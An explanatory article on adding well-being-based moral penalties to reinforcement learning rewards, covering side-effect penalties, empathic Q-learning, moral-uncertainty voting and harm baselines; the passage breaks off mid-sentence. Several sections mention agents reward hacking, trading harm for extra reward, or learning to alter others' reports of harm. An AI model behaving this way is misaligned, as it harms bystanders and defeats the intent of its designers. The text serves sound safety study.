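# Adding well-being-based moral penalties to reinforcement learning rewards

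## Why a reward can ignore harm to others, and what a penalty adds

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the *agent*, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game, a simulated street or a warehouse, and after each action it receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that collects more reward. A designer decides what earns reward, usually with a task in mind, such as finishing a level or delivering a parcel. The reward often leaves out the effects of the agent's behaviour on people, animals and other agents. One remedy is a *well-being penalty*, which subtracts an amount from the reward that grows with the harm the agent does to them. The formula is short, and most of the work goes into deciding whose harm counts, estimating that harm, and choosing how much task performance to give up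 to reduce it.

### States, actions and returns

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, defines the usual terms. At each time step, the agent receives a *state*, a description of its situation that includes everything about the past that matters for the future. It picks an *action*, and the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, which is always a single number. The agent chooses its actions according to a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

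The agent's aim is to make the *return* as large as possible. In the simplest case the return is the sum of the rewards from now until the end of the episode, an episode being one self-contained run such as a single delivery. Designers often make later rewards count for less, and the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 1 every reward counts in full, however late it comes. With γ = 0 only the next one counts.

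The *value function* V(s) is the return an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows a given policy. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An agent that has the Q-values of the best policy can maximize its expected long-term return just by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

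### The robot and the garden

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) give a small example in *Be Considerate*. Their agents lose 1 for every step on the way to an exit. The shortest path runs through a garden, and the garden's owner loses 20 when someone walks through it. In the version used here, the agent is a delivery robot. The short route takes 4 steps and crosses the neighbour's garden, while the long route takes 8 steps and harms nobody. The robot's first step commits it to one route, and there is no discounting (γ = 1).

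The robot's reward is −1 on every step, a common way to encourage speed. The short route therefore has a return of −4 and the long route a return of −8. These are also the Q-values of the two possible first steps. Because −4 is higher, a robot that has learned the task perfectly will take the short route across the garden on every delivery.

Put the neighbour into the sum, in the same units, and the ranking turns over:

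| Route | Robot's return | Neighbour's loss | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, through the garden | −4 | −20 | −24 |
| Long, around it | −8 | 0 | −8 |

The robot saves 4 by taking the short route, and the neighbour loses 20, but training doesn't use the neighbour's loss. If that loss were 2,000, the robot would learn the same Q-values and still take the short route. If the harmless route were shortened to 3 steps, the robot would keep off the flowers because that route was faster, while still giving no weight to the neighbour's loss. Whether the neighbour is harmed depends entirely on where the fastest route runs.

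Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described the general problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects", and an agent that maximises it may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage on the task. Their example is a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room, because the reward covers only the box. They class this as a wrong objective, which leads to harmful results even with perfect learning and unlimited data. More training therefore does not help, and could remove the occasions when a half-trained robot avoids the harm by accident.

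An agent can cause small or large harms without any hostile aim. In *13.10 Social Impact*, a section of an online AI textbook, a delivery robot is told to be as quick as possible, and its best course by that standard may include spilling coffee on the carpet or running over a cat. Murphy retells Nick Bostrom's much larger example, in which an agent rewarded for making paper clips turns the whole world into a factory because the user forgot to rule out killing people. Murphy classes this as *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the written reward while failing at what the designer wanted. Amodei and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from side effects, and the garden example shows why the distinction is useful. The robot there delivers the parcel quickly, as its designer wanted, and uses no trick to do so, but the designer left the harm to the neighbour out of the reward.

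Trained agents in more complex environments have the same incentive. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) use Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and climbs a technology tree. They write that an agent rewarded only for progress will strip a forest bare or kill a harmless creature for a few more points.

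### Putting a price on harm

The basic formula for a well-being penalty is

R_total = R_env − λ · H

R_env is the *environment reward*, the task reward the agent would receive without the moral term. H is the estimated harm that the latest step does to others, or zero if it does none. The *penalty weight* λ, which is zero or larger, converts harm into units of environment reward. R_total is the reward the agent learns from.

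H has to be estimated because a robot can't directly measure how its neighbour feels. The estimate comes from a *moral signal*, which is any number, hand-written or produced by a trained model, that measures how bad an action or outcome is for others. Sutton and Barto's chapter contains a crude one. For a robot that collects empty cans, the chapter suggests a reward of +1 per can, and perhaps a negative reward when the robot bumps into things "or when somebody yells at it". A yell is easy to detect and gives some evidence of how a bystander is faring, but a robot relying on it would miss anyone who suffers quietly or is out of earshot.

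Because a return is a sum of rewards, the deduction passes straight through to it:

G_total = G_env − λ(h₁ + γh₂ + γ²h₃ + …)

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the harms at successive steps. This is how a penalty can change a decision well before any harm occurs. The robot pays when it steps onto the flower bed, but the charge lowers the Q-value of the first step towards the garden, and that is where the robot chooses. It also follows that a discount factor below 1 shrinks distant harm along with distant reward.

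In the garden, H is 20 for the crossing and 0 everywhere else, so the short route returns −4 − 20λ and the long route returns −8. With λ = 0 the robot behaves as before, and once λ exceeds 0.2 it takes the long route. With λ = 1 the two returns are −24 and −8, the same as the joint totals in the table. The learning method is the same for every value of λ.

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) gives a philosophical reason for writing H as a separate function. It argues that an agent's ordinary reward can be a basis for prudence (self-interest), but that morality needs its own reward function. It also notes that a single moral reward signal leaves room for only one kind of moral reason. H has the same limit, because it has to combine different kinds of wrong, such as breaking a promise and breaking someone's leg, into one number.

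*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) uses an additive reward of this kind. An agent moves around a bridge that people also use, and its reward is the sum of an instrumental part and a moral part. The moral part is −1 if a person is pushed into the water and +1 if all persons are rescued. It has no λ, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1. Because the moral part can be positive, the moral rewards for a push and a later rescue sum to zero when there is no discounting. A pure penalty only subtracts, so a later good deed cannot cancel it. In their main formulas, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues instead add other agents' expected returns to the agent's own, so the agent gains by helping others as well as by not harming them.

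A serious objection to any formula of this type is that an agent can accept the penalty in exchange for a larger reward. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) advises against subtracting a penalty for norm violations because, with unbounded rewards, nothing guarantees that the penalty will always outweigh the reward from a violation. Its own agent keeps two Q-functions, one for expected reward and one for the expected number of violations. The paper also considers and rejects multiplying the reward by zero whenever a violation occurs. That would raise a negative reward to zero and treat two violations as no worse than one. In the garden, trespassing on the flower bed would give a reward of 0, which is better than the −1 for an ordinary step.

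How much the objection matters depends on the task. Crossing the garden can never save the robot more than 4, so a modest λ is always enough to deter it. In an open-ended game where points keep accumulating, no fixed λ can guarantee this. But designers sometimes want a large enough reward to outweigh the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares a robot that could walk round a vase with one that has to make an omelette. A flat ban on irreversible acts would save the vase but also prevent the omelette, however large the reward for making it. A penalty of the right size outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase, but not the reward for making the omelette.

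### Harm, forbidden acts and changes to the world

H can stand for several different quantities without changing the form of the algebra. A well-being penalty depends on how much worse off others become. A *rule-based penalty* applies to forbidden acts, whether or not they cause harm. A *side-effect penalty* applies to changes to the world, including welcome ones.

Singh and colleagues use rule-based penalties. One of their training methods gives the agent the game reward minus λ·c, where c is the number of violations in that step. They define violations in three ways. Under the first rule, killing a cow, a bat or a snail is a violation, so every violation harms a creature. Under the second, the agent may take 8 units of wood per episode and the ninth is a violation, although taking the ninth need not leave any creature worse off than taking the eighth. Under the third, killing a hostile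 creature more than 5 tiles away is a violation, while a closer kill counts as self-defence and isn't penalized, even though the creature dies in both cases.

Penalties based on rules and on well-being can also favour different actions. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a design for self-driving cars, includes an optional penalty of each kind. Its "utilitarian" penalty is proportional to the number of people injured. Its "Kantian" penalty applies when the car deliberately swerves through a pedestrian to reduce the number of injuries elsewhere. If the car can injure one person by swerving or five by driving on, the utilitarian penalty is lower for swerving, but swerving incurs the Kantian penalty. Someone who thinks it is wrong to use a person as a means, however many injuries that prevents, will want the rule even if harm can be measured better. Rules are also practical, because a detector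 can register that the robot has entered a garden without anyone having to estimate what the garden means to its owner.

A side effect, in the definition given by *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, is a change that the system's actions bring about and that the objective did not specify. Krakovna and colleagues write the penalised reward as

r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

where s′ is the state after the action, b is a *baseline* state for comparison (for instance, the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing), d measures how far apart the two are, and β does the job of λ. Some versions of d charge for every difference in what the agent could go on to achieve, and others charge only for losses. In both cases, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out, the abilities that count are the agent's own. The neighbour does not come into it.

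A general penalty for changing the environment spares the designer from trying to list every kind of damage an agent could do. The designer can penalize breaking a vase, but a room also contains electrical sockets, walls and much else. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because they disturb a status quo that may reflect what people want. But they regard avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding harm to the interests of others: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

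Measuring the size of an agent's effect can also understate harm. Amodei and colleagues discuss penalising *empowerment*, a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. A button that cuts the electricity to a million houses counts as one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone.

A few variations on the garden separate the three penalties. Take the rule to be "do not enter private gardens".

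| What the robot does | Well-being penalty | Rule-based penalty | Side-effect penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramples the flower bed | Charge | Charge | Charge |
| Crosses on a paved path, and the neighbour does not mind | None | Charge | None |
| Clears away fallen branches that the neighbour wanted gone | None | Charge | Charge, if the measure counts every change |
| Sounds its horn in the street at night and wakes the neighbour | Charge | None | Little or none |

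Only the well-being column follows the neighbour's interests in every row, assuming the estimate of harm is right. If the designer never thought of the tenant in the basement flat, H is zero for anything the robot does to her. A side-effect penalty might still catch some of that harm, because it doesn't depend on a list of who matters. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), an early attempt to make an agent take others into account, describes the two approaches as likely complementary for agents that must avoid side effects. A robot with both penalties would lose reward at one rate for the neighbour's loss and at a lower rate for flattening the window box of a tenant it has no record of.

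## Choosing whose well-being counts and estimating it

The designer's list of those whose losses count left out the tenant in the basement flat. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues make this list explicit by giving each agent a *caring coefficient* α, the weight on its expected return. In their original garden example, three agents are heading for the exit, and the first cares equally about itself and the third. As with λ for the delivery robot, raising the garden owner's α from 0 to 1 makes the first agent go around the flowers. With α = 10, it accepts a penalty of 50 to build a fence that protects the garden but also forces the third agent onto the longer path. The third agent's return is still included, but its extra steps have little weight compared with the owner's loss.

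Some of those an agent affects arrive only after it has finished. In a crafting game from the same paper, two agents need the only key to a factory, one after the other. If the first gives no weight to the second, it makes its box and leaves with the key, and the second can't do its job. That harm happens after the first agent's episode has ended, so the estimate has to account for the state in which an agent leaves the environment.

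Lists can also cover less than they appear to. Singh and colleagues penalise only one kind of violation in each training run, so an agent that loses reward for cutting too much wood can kill cows without losing any. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests language-model agents without any list. The agents drive tractors on a farm where they can harm animals, and their goal doesn't mention the harm. One briefing tells them to behave as they judge a moral agent should, without defining "moral".

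Software might eventually identify the beings whose well-being could count, and *Artificial Empathy* (2026) works towards detecting agents without supervision. But acting like an agent is different from being vulnerable to harm, so a detector could include a robotic lawnmower because it pursues a goal and miss a sleeping baby because it hardly moves.

### Sources of an estimate

The most direct way to estimate another agent's well-being is to use its own reward or value function. The designer can look this up in a simulation but has to obtain it some other way elsewhere. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but don't work out how to do it. They warn that an agent with the wrong value functions may appear to protect well-being when it does not. Even a correct reward function is useful only if it tracks how well the agent it belongs to is doing.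 The delivery robot, for example, loses 1 for every step, but few people would say that taking more steps harms it.

When the other agent's reward is unknown, *inverse reinforcement learning* infers one from its behaviour, assuming that it acts to get what it values. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and their sizes can differ greatly. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, George and colleagues, 2023) uses games in which a learner shares a grid with another agent and can help it or, in some games, harm it. An earlier method inferred the other agent's rewards and then scaled them so that their total absolute size matched the learner's. In one game, this method failed to infer that the other agent minded being harmed, and the learner harmed that agent about as often as a selfish agent did.

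Designers often settle for counting something such as health points, resources or deaths. Singh and colleagues count deaths by comparing the game's state before and after each step. The game they use, Craftax, already has achievement flags for kills, but each flag switches on only once per creature type per episode, so killing thirty cows would look the same as killing one. Their detector registered zero kills for a policy that never attacked and many for one that always did. It does not count injuries that don't kill the animal.

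People can label outcomes directly if they see enough of the situation to recognise the harm. A trained predictor, such as a classifier that scores written descriptions, extends these labels to new cases but tends to repeat the labellers' mistakes. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, list some of the things such a predictor would have to recognise: bodily harm or the risk of it, the emotional responses of humans and animals, and breaches of laws or social norms.

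The neighbour could also tell the robot that she is upset. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* suggests letting the other agent signal when it has suffered a large loss, so that the learner can correct a wrong guess. This only works for those who can send the signal, which excludes most animals and people who have not arrived yet. It also assumes that the reports are honest and comparable. An agent that earns reward from the reports may learn to change them without helping anyone.

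### Empathic Deep Q-Learning

The remaining source is the learner's own experience. A robot that has learned that falling is bad for it can guess that falling is bad for others. Empathic Deep Q-Learning turns this guess into an algorithm. It extends the deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, and repeats five steps:

1. The first network, Q, learns from the agent's own reward as usual. Its training target is y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the latest reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.
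2. The program locates the nearest other agent and builds an imagined state, s′ₑₘₚ, in which the two have changed places.
3. Q scores the imagined state. The result is the return the learner would expect if it stood where the other agent stands.
4. A second network, Qₑₘₚ, trains on a weighted sum of the two values: yₑₘₚ = β · y + (1 − β) · γ · max Q(s′ₑₘₚ, a′).
5. The agent takes the action with the highest Qₑₘₚ, apart from occasional random moves during training.

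The weight β is the agent's *selfishness*. When β is 1, the method reduces to ordinary Q-learning, and when β is 0, only the other agent's estimated value matters. Suppose one move is worth 10 to a robot but leaves a cat in a position worth 2, while another is worth 9 to each of them. The first move scores 2 + 8β and the second scores 9, so the robot chooses the second move whenever β is below 0.875.

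The first test put a robot and a randomly wandering cat in a small room. The robot earned a reward of 1 for every step it stayed operative, up to 500 steps. In a collision, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other. The episode ended if the robot was harmed, but if the cat was harmed, it left the room and the episode continued. Over five runs per setting, less selfish robots harmed fewer cats, but they learned more slowly and survived for less time. The selfish robots had an advantage because harming the cat removed the only danger in the room. The less selfish robots eventually learned to survive without harming the cat. An ordinary agent with a hand-written penalty of 100 per harmed cat also did less harm.

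In the second test, a robot and a human who moved at random shared nine batteries. For each of them, the first battery collected was worth 1.0, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. A robot that took all nine would collect 5.4, while a split of five and four would be worth 7.4 in total. The equality score was twice the smaller total divided by the sum of both, so a perfectly even split scored 1. This score was highest at β = 0.5. Fully selfish robots hoarded batteries, and at β = 0.25 the robot ended up with fewer than the human.

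These results show that the mechanism works when its main assumption is true. The cat could be harmed in the same way as the robot, and the human valued batteries on the same schedule as the robot did. The program also gave the robot the other agent's location, even when that agent was out of sight, and used hand-written code to build the swapped state.

The assumption fails when the agent and the other individual have different needs. For example, if a robot that earns reward for plugging itself into a wall socket imagines itself in the place of a cat beside the socket, it will conclude that the cat is doing well. It will also miss the cat's hunger if it has never experienced anything similar. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) makes the same objection, that running another's state through one's own network assumes both have similar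 tasks. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* suggests separating rewards by type, so that those concerning physical harm apply to many kinds of agent and those for tasks apply to few.

Senadeera and colleagues train another network to alter the other agent's state. It changes the state as little as it can while making the learner's best action there match what the other agent did. For example, if the learner collects green pellets and the other agent heads for red ones, the network can swap the colours. The learner's Q-values for the altered state then serve as estimates of the other agent's Q-values. In two games that gave the learner 10 points for harming the other agent, this method produced less harm than selfish training or the earlier inference method, but more than a hand-written swap. The method needs a record of the other agent's behaviour, a separate network for each agent, and some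 equivalent in the learner's world for whatever the other agent cares about.

### Adding up well-being

If the list includes more than one person, a single H has to combine their losses. Suppose the delivery robot has two routes of equal length. One crosses the neighbour's garden, and the other passes the tenant's bedroom and wakes her.

| Route | Neighbour | Tenant | Sum | Sum with the tenant's numbers × 10 |
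|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the garden | −20 | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Past the bedroom | 0 | −6 | −6 | −60 |

The first sum favours waking the tenant and the second favours crossing the garden. The choice reverses once the multiplier passes about 3.3. Multiplying all the tenant's numbers by ten doesn't change how she ranks the outcomes or which gambles she would accept. We therefore can't tell from her choices which column is right, even with a better algorithm for inferring rewards.

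Adding a constant to the tenant's numbers doesn't change the robot's choice here, because it shifts both sums equally. It can change the choice if the robot considers only whoever is worst off, an option that *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* mentions as an alternative to averaging. With the original numbers, the robot would wake the tenant, since −6 is better than −20. Subtracting 30 from both of the tenant's numbers makes her the worst off on either route, so the robot crosses the garden, which is better for her. A worst-off rule therefore needs a shared zero point as well as the comparable units that a sum needs.

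Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call comparing well-being between individuals a classic philosophical problem. They say that caring coefficients could correct for different scales, though the right values may be hard to find. One workaround is to rescale everyone's values to run from 0 at their worst outcome to 1 at their best, but this gives someone who could lose a flower the same range as someone who could lose a leg. Swapping positions avoids rescaling because a single Q-function produces every estimate, and Senadeera and colleagues count similar scales as an advantage of their method. However, the estimates use the learner's scale, so if a kick hurts the cat twice as much as it hurts the robot, the method still assigns the cat the robot's value.

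### When moral theories disagree about harm

Even if people agreed on the size of every loss, they could still disagree about which losses the agent should be held responsible for. Utilitarian theories count all harm, whether the agent causes it or fails to prevent it. Deontological theories, which judge actions by rules, often treat causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it. The basic penalty already reflects a position on this question, since it covers harm the robot causes but not harm it could have prevented.

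Ecoffet and Lehman train agents that divide their *credence*, or degree of belief, between moral theories. Each theory i has a credence Cᵢ and its own reward function Wᵢ. The obvious way to combine them, a weighted sum R = Σ CᵢWᵢ, is again sensitive to the scale of each reward function. Their main example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. Under utilitarianism, diverting it scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. Under deontology, the scores are −1 and 0. With X = 5 and equal credence, diverting totals −1 and doing nothing totals −2.5, so the agent diverts the trolley. If deontology's −1 becomes −10, diverting totals −5.5 and the agent does nothing. Agents trained on the two versions behaved differently, although both represent the same deontological preferences.

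A theory with large enough numbers can dominate even when it has little credence. *Accounting for Context* (2026) calls the outcome *fanatical* when such a theory has an outsized effect. Ecoffet and Lehman address this with *proportional say*, the principle that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of its numbers. They test two voting systems based on it.

In *Nash voting*, each theory is represented by its own learning agent, which tries to get the best result for that theory and can vote tactically. These agents have equal budgets to spend on votes for or against actions over an episode. The program weights the votes by the credence in each theory, and the main agent takes the winning action.

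*Variance voting* removes the tactics by calculating each vote from the theory's Q-values:

voteᵢ(a) = Cᵢ · (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ(s) is the theory's average Q-value over the available actions, and σᵢ² is the variance of its Q-values across actions, averaged over the states the agent visits. Multiplying a theory's Q-values by ten also multiplies σᵢ by ten, so its vote stays the same.

A trolley problem with three options shows the difference between the two systems. The agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or let it hit X people. In the table, X is 6, the theories have equal credence, and the agent faces only this decision. The table shows the votes before they are weighted by credence.

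| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Utilitarian vote | Deontological vote | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.93 | −1.37 | −0.22 |
| Divert | −2 | −1 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Do nothing | −6 | 0 | −1.39 | 0.98 | −0.20 |

Diverting ranks first under neither theory but is acceptable under both, and it is chosen for any credence in utilitarianism between about 24% and 79%. In Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, variance voting also chose this compromise, while Nash voting essentially never did, because the theory with more credence cast all its votes for its top-ranked action. For the same reason, the number of people on the track did not affect the result of Nash voting in the simpler two-option problem. The result became somewhat sensitive to the stakes when the agent faced two such problems in a row, because votes saved in the first could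 be used in the second.

Variance voting has a different weakness: adding an option that no theory favours can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman show this by adding to the two-option problem a "doomsday" action that utilitarianism scores at −300 and deontology at −10. Neither theory favours it, but it increases utilitarianism's variance far more, so utilitarianism's vote on the other options counts for less. With X = 5 and only one decision to make, the utilitarian credence needed to divert the trolley rises from 50% to about 89%. Deleting the doomsday option would fix this case, but the fix fails if a third theory, with a tiny credence, favours that option. Nash voting doesn't have this problem. However, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any non-random voting system that always respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must make one voter a dictator.

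In reinforcement learning, the theories vote at every step, which creates a problem that a single vote doesn't have. In another version, the agent must lie to a guard before it can push the man. Standard Q-learning computes each theory's Q-values as if that theory will choose the next action, so utilitarianism votes heavily for the lie but then often loses the vote on the push, in which case the agent has lied without saving anyone. Ecoffet and Lehman largely fix this by training each theory's Q-values on the actions the agent actually takes next. Their experiments use small grids and a single training run per variant, so they are better evidence of how voting rules can fail than of how the rules would perform in a realistic environment.

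Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, instead imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. Their preferred version builds on proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Actually drawing lots would be dangerous for an agent that decides thousands of times a day. Ecoffet and Lehman give the example of a theory with 0.1% credence that favours shutting down the internet forever, which an agent that draws lots at every step will eventually do.

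Voting may also be unnecessary. Ecoffet and Lehman assume that some theories have no common scale, but they acknowledge that one might exist and be hard to find. If so, researchers could try to infer it from experts' scores or their choices in difficult cases, and the simple weighted sum would be enough.

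## Turning well-being into a penalty term

A designer who has decided whose well-being counts and can put a number on it still has to turn that number into H. For example, a neighbour's well-being might start at 10, fall to 6 when the robot crosses the garden, stay at 6 for one more step and then return to 10. With a discount factor of 0.9 and λ = 1, this same sequence can lower the robot's return by 7.6, 4, 0.76 or 0, depending on how the designer writes the penalty.

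Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give a family of rewards that covers most of the options. In most of them, the acting agent finishes before anyone else starts, and the others then follow fixed policies. The agent receives its own reward r₁, multiplied by a coefficient α₁, at every step. At the last step it also receives a term for the others:

r = α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · F(s′)

Here s′ is the state in which the agent stops, and F measures how good that state is for whoever comes next. Because the agent may not know what the others want, the designer supplies a set of possible value functions V, with a probability P(V) for each. The set can represent several agents or several guesses about one agent.

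| Version | F, the term for others |
|---|---|
| Expected return | Σ P(V) · V(s′) |
| Worst case | The lowest V(s′) among all V with P(V) above zero |
| Losses only | Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state |
| Worst-off individual | The lowest value of αᵢ · E[Vᵢ(s′)] among the individuals i |

E[Vᵢ(s′)] is individual i's expected return, averaged over the guesses about i. In the last row, each individual's own αᵢ replaces the shared α₂. Another version sums αᵢ · E[Vᵢ(s′)] over all individuals, and the three-agent garden example uses it.

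### Harm only, or help as well

The expected-return version penalizes the agent for damaging others' prospects and rewards it for improving them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested it in a simulated kitchen where one agent cooks and another cooks afterwards. Every action carries a penalty of 1, and α₁ = α₂ = 1. They compared this agent with one that had no extra term and one whose extra term counted only its own ability to do the next cook's task. Each cell below gives the extra steps for the first agent, then for the second.

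| Extra term | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, task impossible | 0, task impossible | 0, task impossible | 0, 0 |
| The agent's own future ability | 1, 0 | 1, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| The next agent's expected return | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad task, the agent with no extra term leaves the fridge open and ruins the remaining food. With either extra term, it spends a step closing the door. The next two tasks distinguish the methods because the two cooks differ. In one, the second cook has a peanut allergy, so a quick clean is not enough and the kitchen needs a two-step disinfection. In the salt task, the first cook is tall, and if it plans for a successor like itself, it may leave the salt on the top shelf, where the shorter cook takes longer to get it. The agents in these tests knew the next cook's value function exactly, so the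 results show what the term does when the estimate is right.

In the cookies task, the first agent doesn't need the oven but turns it on, which takes it one extra step and saves the next agent two. Leaving the oven off would have harmed no one, so the agent is helping rather than avoiding harm. A designer may want this behavior in a kitchen but not want a delivery robot to stop and weed gardens.

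The losses-only version removes the incentive to help by capping each value at its starting level. If the next agent could expect −10 at the start, a final state worth −6 to it counts as −10, the same as no change, while one worth −14 counts as −14. When each value function belongs to a different person, a gain for one cannot cancel a loss for another. The agent can still harm someone and then do just enough good for the same person to make up for it, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge.

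Krakovna and colleagues note that a side-effect penalty on every change does more to hinder an agent from making desirable changes than a penalty on decreases alone. With a well-being penalty of this kind, the robot would lose reward for making the neighbour happier.

### The total, the worst case and the worst-off

The rules in the second and fourth rows of the first table both take a minimum, but the worst-off rule protects the individual with the lowest expected value, while the worst-case rule protects against the most pessimistic guess about anyone, however unlikely. Suppose a final state is worth −10 to the neighbour for certain, and either 0 or −18 to the tenant with equal probability. The tenant's average is −9, so the worst-off rule uses the neighbour's −10, while the worst-case rule uses the tenant's −18.

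Another problem is that the worst-off formula behaves sensibly only if the designer first shifts everyone's values below zero. A larger αᵢ makes individual i's number more likely to be the minimum when returns are negative, but less likely when they are positive. If two people expect 10 and 20, tripling the first person's coefficient turns 10 into 30, and the agent then optimizes only for the second person. With positive returns, a coefficient of 0 would make the minimum 0 whatever happened to anyone.

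An example with a doll shows how much the choice of F can change behaviour. Six agents take turns playing with the doll, each entering and leaving by its own door and losing 1 per step. Agent 1 goes first, with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 10, and treats the six agents' value functions as equally likely.

- With the expected return, it leaves the doll as close as possible to most of the agents.
- With the worst case, it leaves the doll where the furthest agent has the shortest walk.
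- With losses only, it puts the doll back where it found it, because moving it would harm agent 6.
- If it considers only its own future, it leaves the doll at its own door, and with no extra term it walks out with the doll.

Each value function here belongs to a different agent, so the worst case is also the worst-off individual. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, an earlier workshop paper by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, reports the same placements with α₂ = 5.

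A designer can also avoid estimating well-being by considering only what others can still do. In reinforcement learning, an *option* is a ready-made skill together with the set of states from which it can start. F can be the share of other agents' options that could start from the final state. In a mail room example, an agent collects a package and has to leave the only key in one of three places. Two of the five other agents can enter Room 1, four can enter Room 2, and all five can enter the common area.

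With α₂ = 1 the agent leaves the key in Room 1, the nearest place. With α₂ = 5 it uses Room 2, and with α₂ = 25 it walks to the common area. The coefficient determines how many extra steps the agent will take so that more people can reach the key. Raising the share of people who can reach it from two fifths to four fifths is worth 0.4 of a step when α₂ is 1 and two steps when it is 5. This version gives the same credit for each person who can reach the key, even if one wants a birthday card and another needs insulin.

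### Paying along the way or at the end

A penalty applied at the end of a task depends only on the state the agent leaves behind. In the opening example, the neighbour's well-being is back at 10 when the robot finishes, so this penalty is zero. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe an agent that keeps a shared tool for its whole shift, long after it has stopped needing it. If it returns the tool at closing time, the final state is perfect even though everyone else has lost a day's work. They suggest that an end-of-task penalty suits cases such as a household robot working while the residents are out. This kind of penalty can also give an agent a reason not to finish the task.

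For agents that act at the same time, they use a reward that applies at every step:

r = α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + Σ αᵢ · E[rᵢ(s, a, s′)]

The acting agent now receives a share of the others' gains and losses as those gains and losses occur. The designer has to know or guess the others' reward functions instead of their value functions. If the agent keeps receiving reward until everyone has finished, the formula also covers agents that act in turn.

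*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) combines the two approaches. The agent receives a bonus for its own ability to complete possible later tasks. It gets a fraction 1 − γ of the bonus in each state before the final one, and the full bonus in the final state. Here 1 − γ represents the probability that the current task stops at that point and another begins.

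After discounting, the weights on the successive states add up to 1, so the agent maximizes a weighted average over its whole path. At γ = 0.9, the four weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.729. If we replace the agent's own abilities with the neighbour's well-being, the average is about 9.32 instead of 10, so the temporary harm lowers the robot's score by 0.68. A penalty applied only at the end of the task would be zero, but 0.68 is still small because most of the weight falls on the final state.

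### Worse off than what?

Every loss needs a baseline, the state of affairs that counts as no harm. Krakovna and colleagues compare three.

The *starting-state baseline* is the state of the world when the agent began. It is easy to record, but using it penalises the agent for every later loss, whatever the cause. Suppose a storm would have reduced the neighbour's well-being from 10 to 7 while the robot was out, and the robot tramples the flowers, which leaves the neighbour at 5. The loss against the starting state is 5. If the robot had instead pulled a cover over the greenhouse and kept the neighbour at 9, it would still be penalised for a loss of 1.

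The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing for the whole episode. The neighbour's well-being would then be 7, so the trampling counts as a loss of 2 and the greenhouse cover as no loss.

The *stepwise inaction baseline* is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing only at its latest step. Using it can give a very different total. Suppose the well-being of the neighbour in the opening example changes only when the robot acts. Compared with a whole episode of inaction, the neighbour is 4 short after both the first and second steps. With the stepwise baseline, only the first step counts, because the neighbour would still have been at 6 if the robot had done nothing at the second.

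The stepwise version has trouble with delayed harm. If the robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is intact at that step, and when it later falls off the end, the baseline already includes the broken vase. To catch this, the program has to run both the actual state and the baseline state forward with the robot inactive and compare the results. Krakovna and colleagues later recommended running the baseline from the start of the episode, because the stepwise version can still miss some delayed effects. A poorly chosen baseline can also reward unwanted behaviour. With the starting-state baseline, for example, an agent may interfere with other people to keep the world as it was.

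"Doing nothing" can be hard to define too. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, and a spilled coffee doesn't count as a loss relative to that baseline. The baseline is meant to describe what happens by default, which may be neither safe nor good.

### Counterfactual harm

The baselines above compare states of the world. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the person affected. They formalize an idea from philosophy, the counterfactual comparative account, which holds that an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. Their definition compares what happened with what would have happened to the same person under a *default action*, which might be doing nothing, giving a placebo or following standard medical practice:

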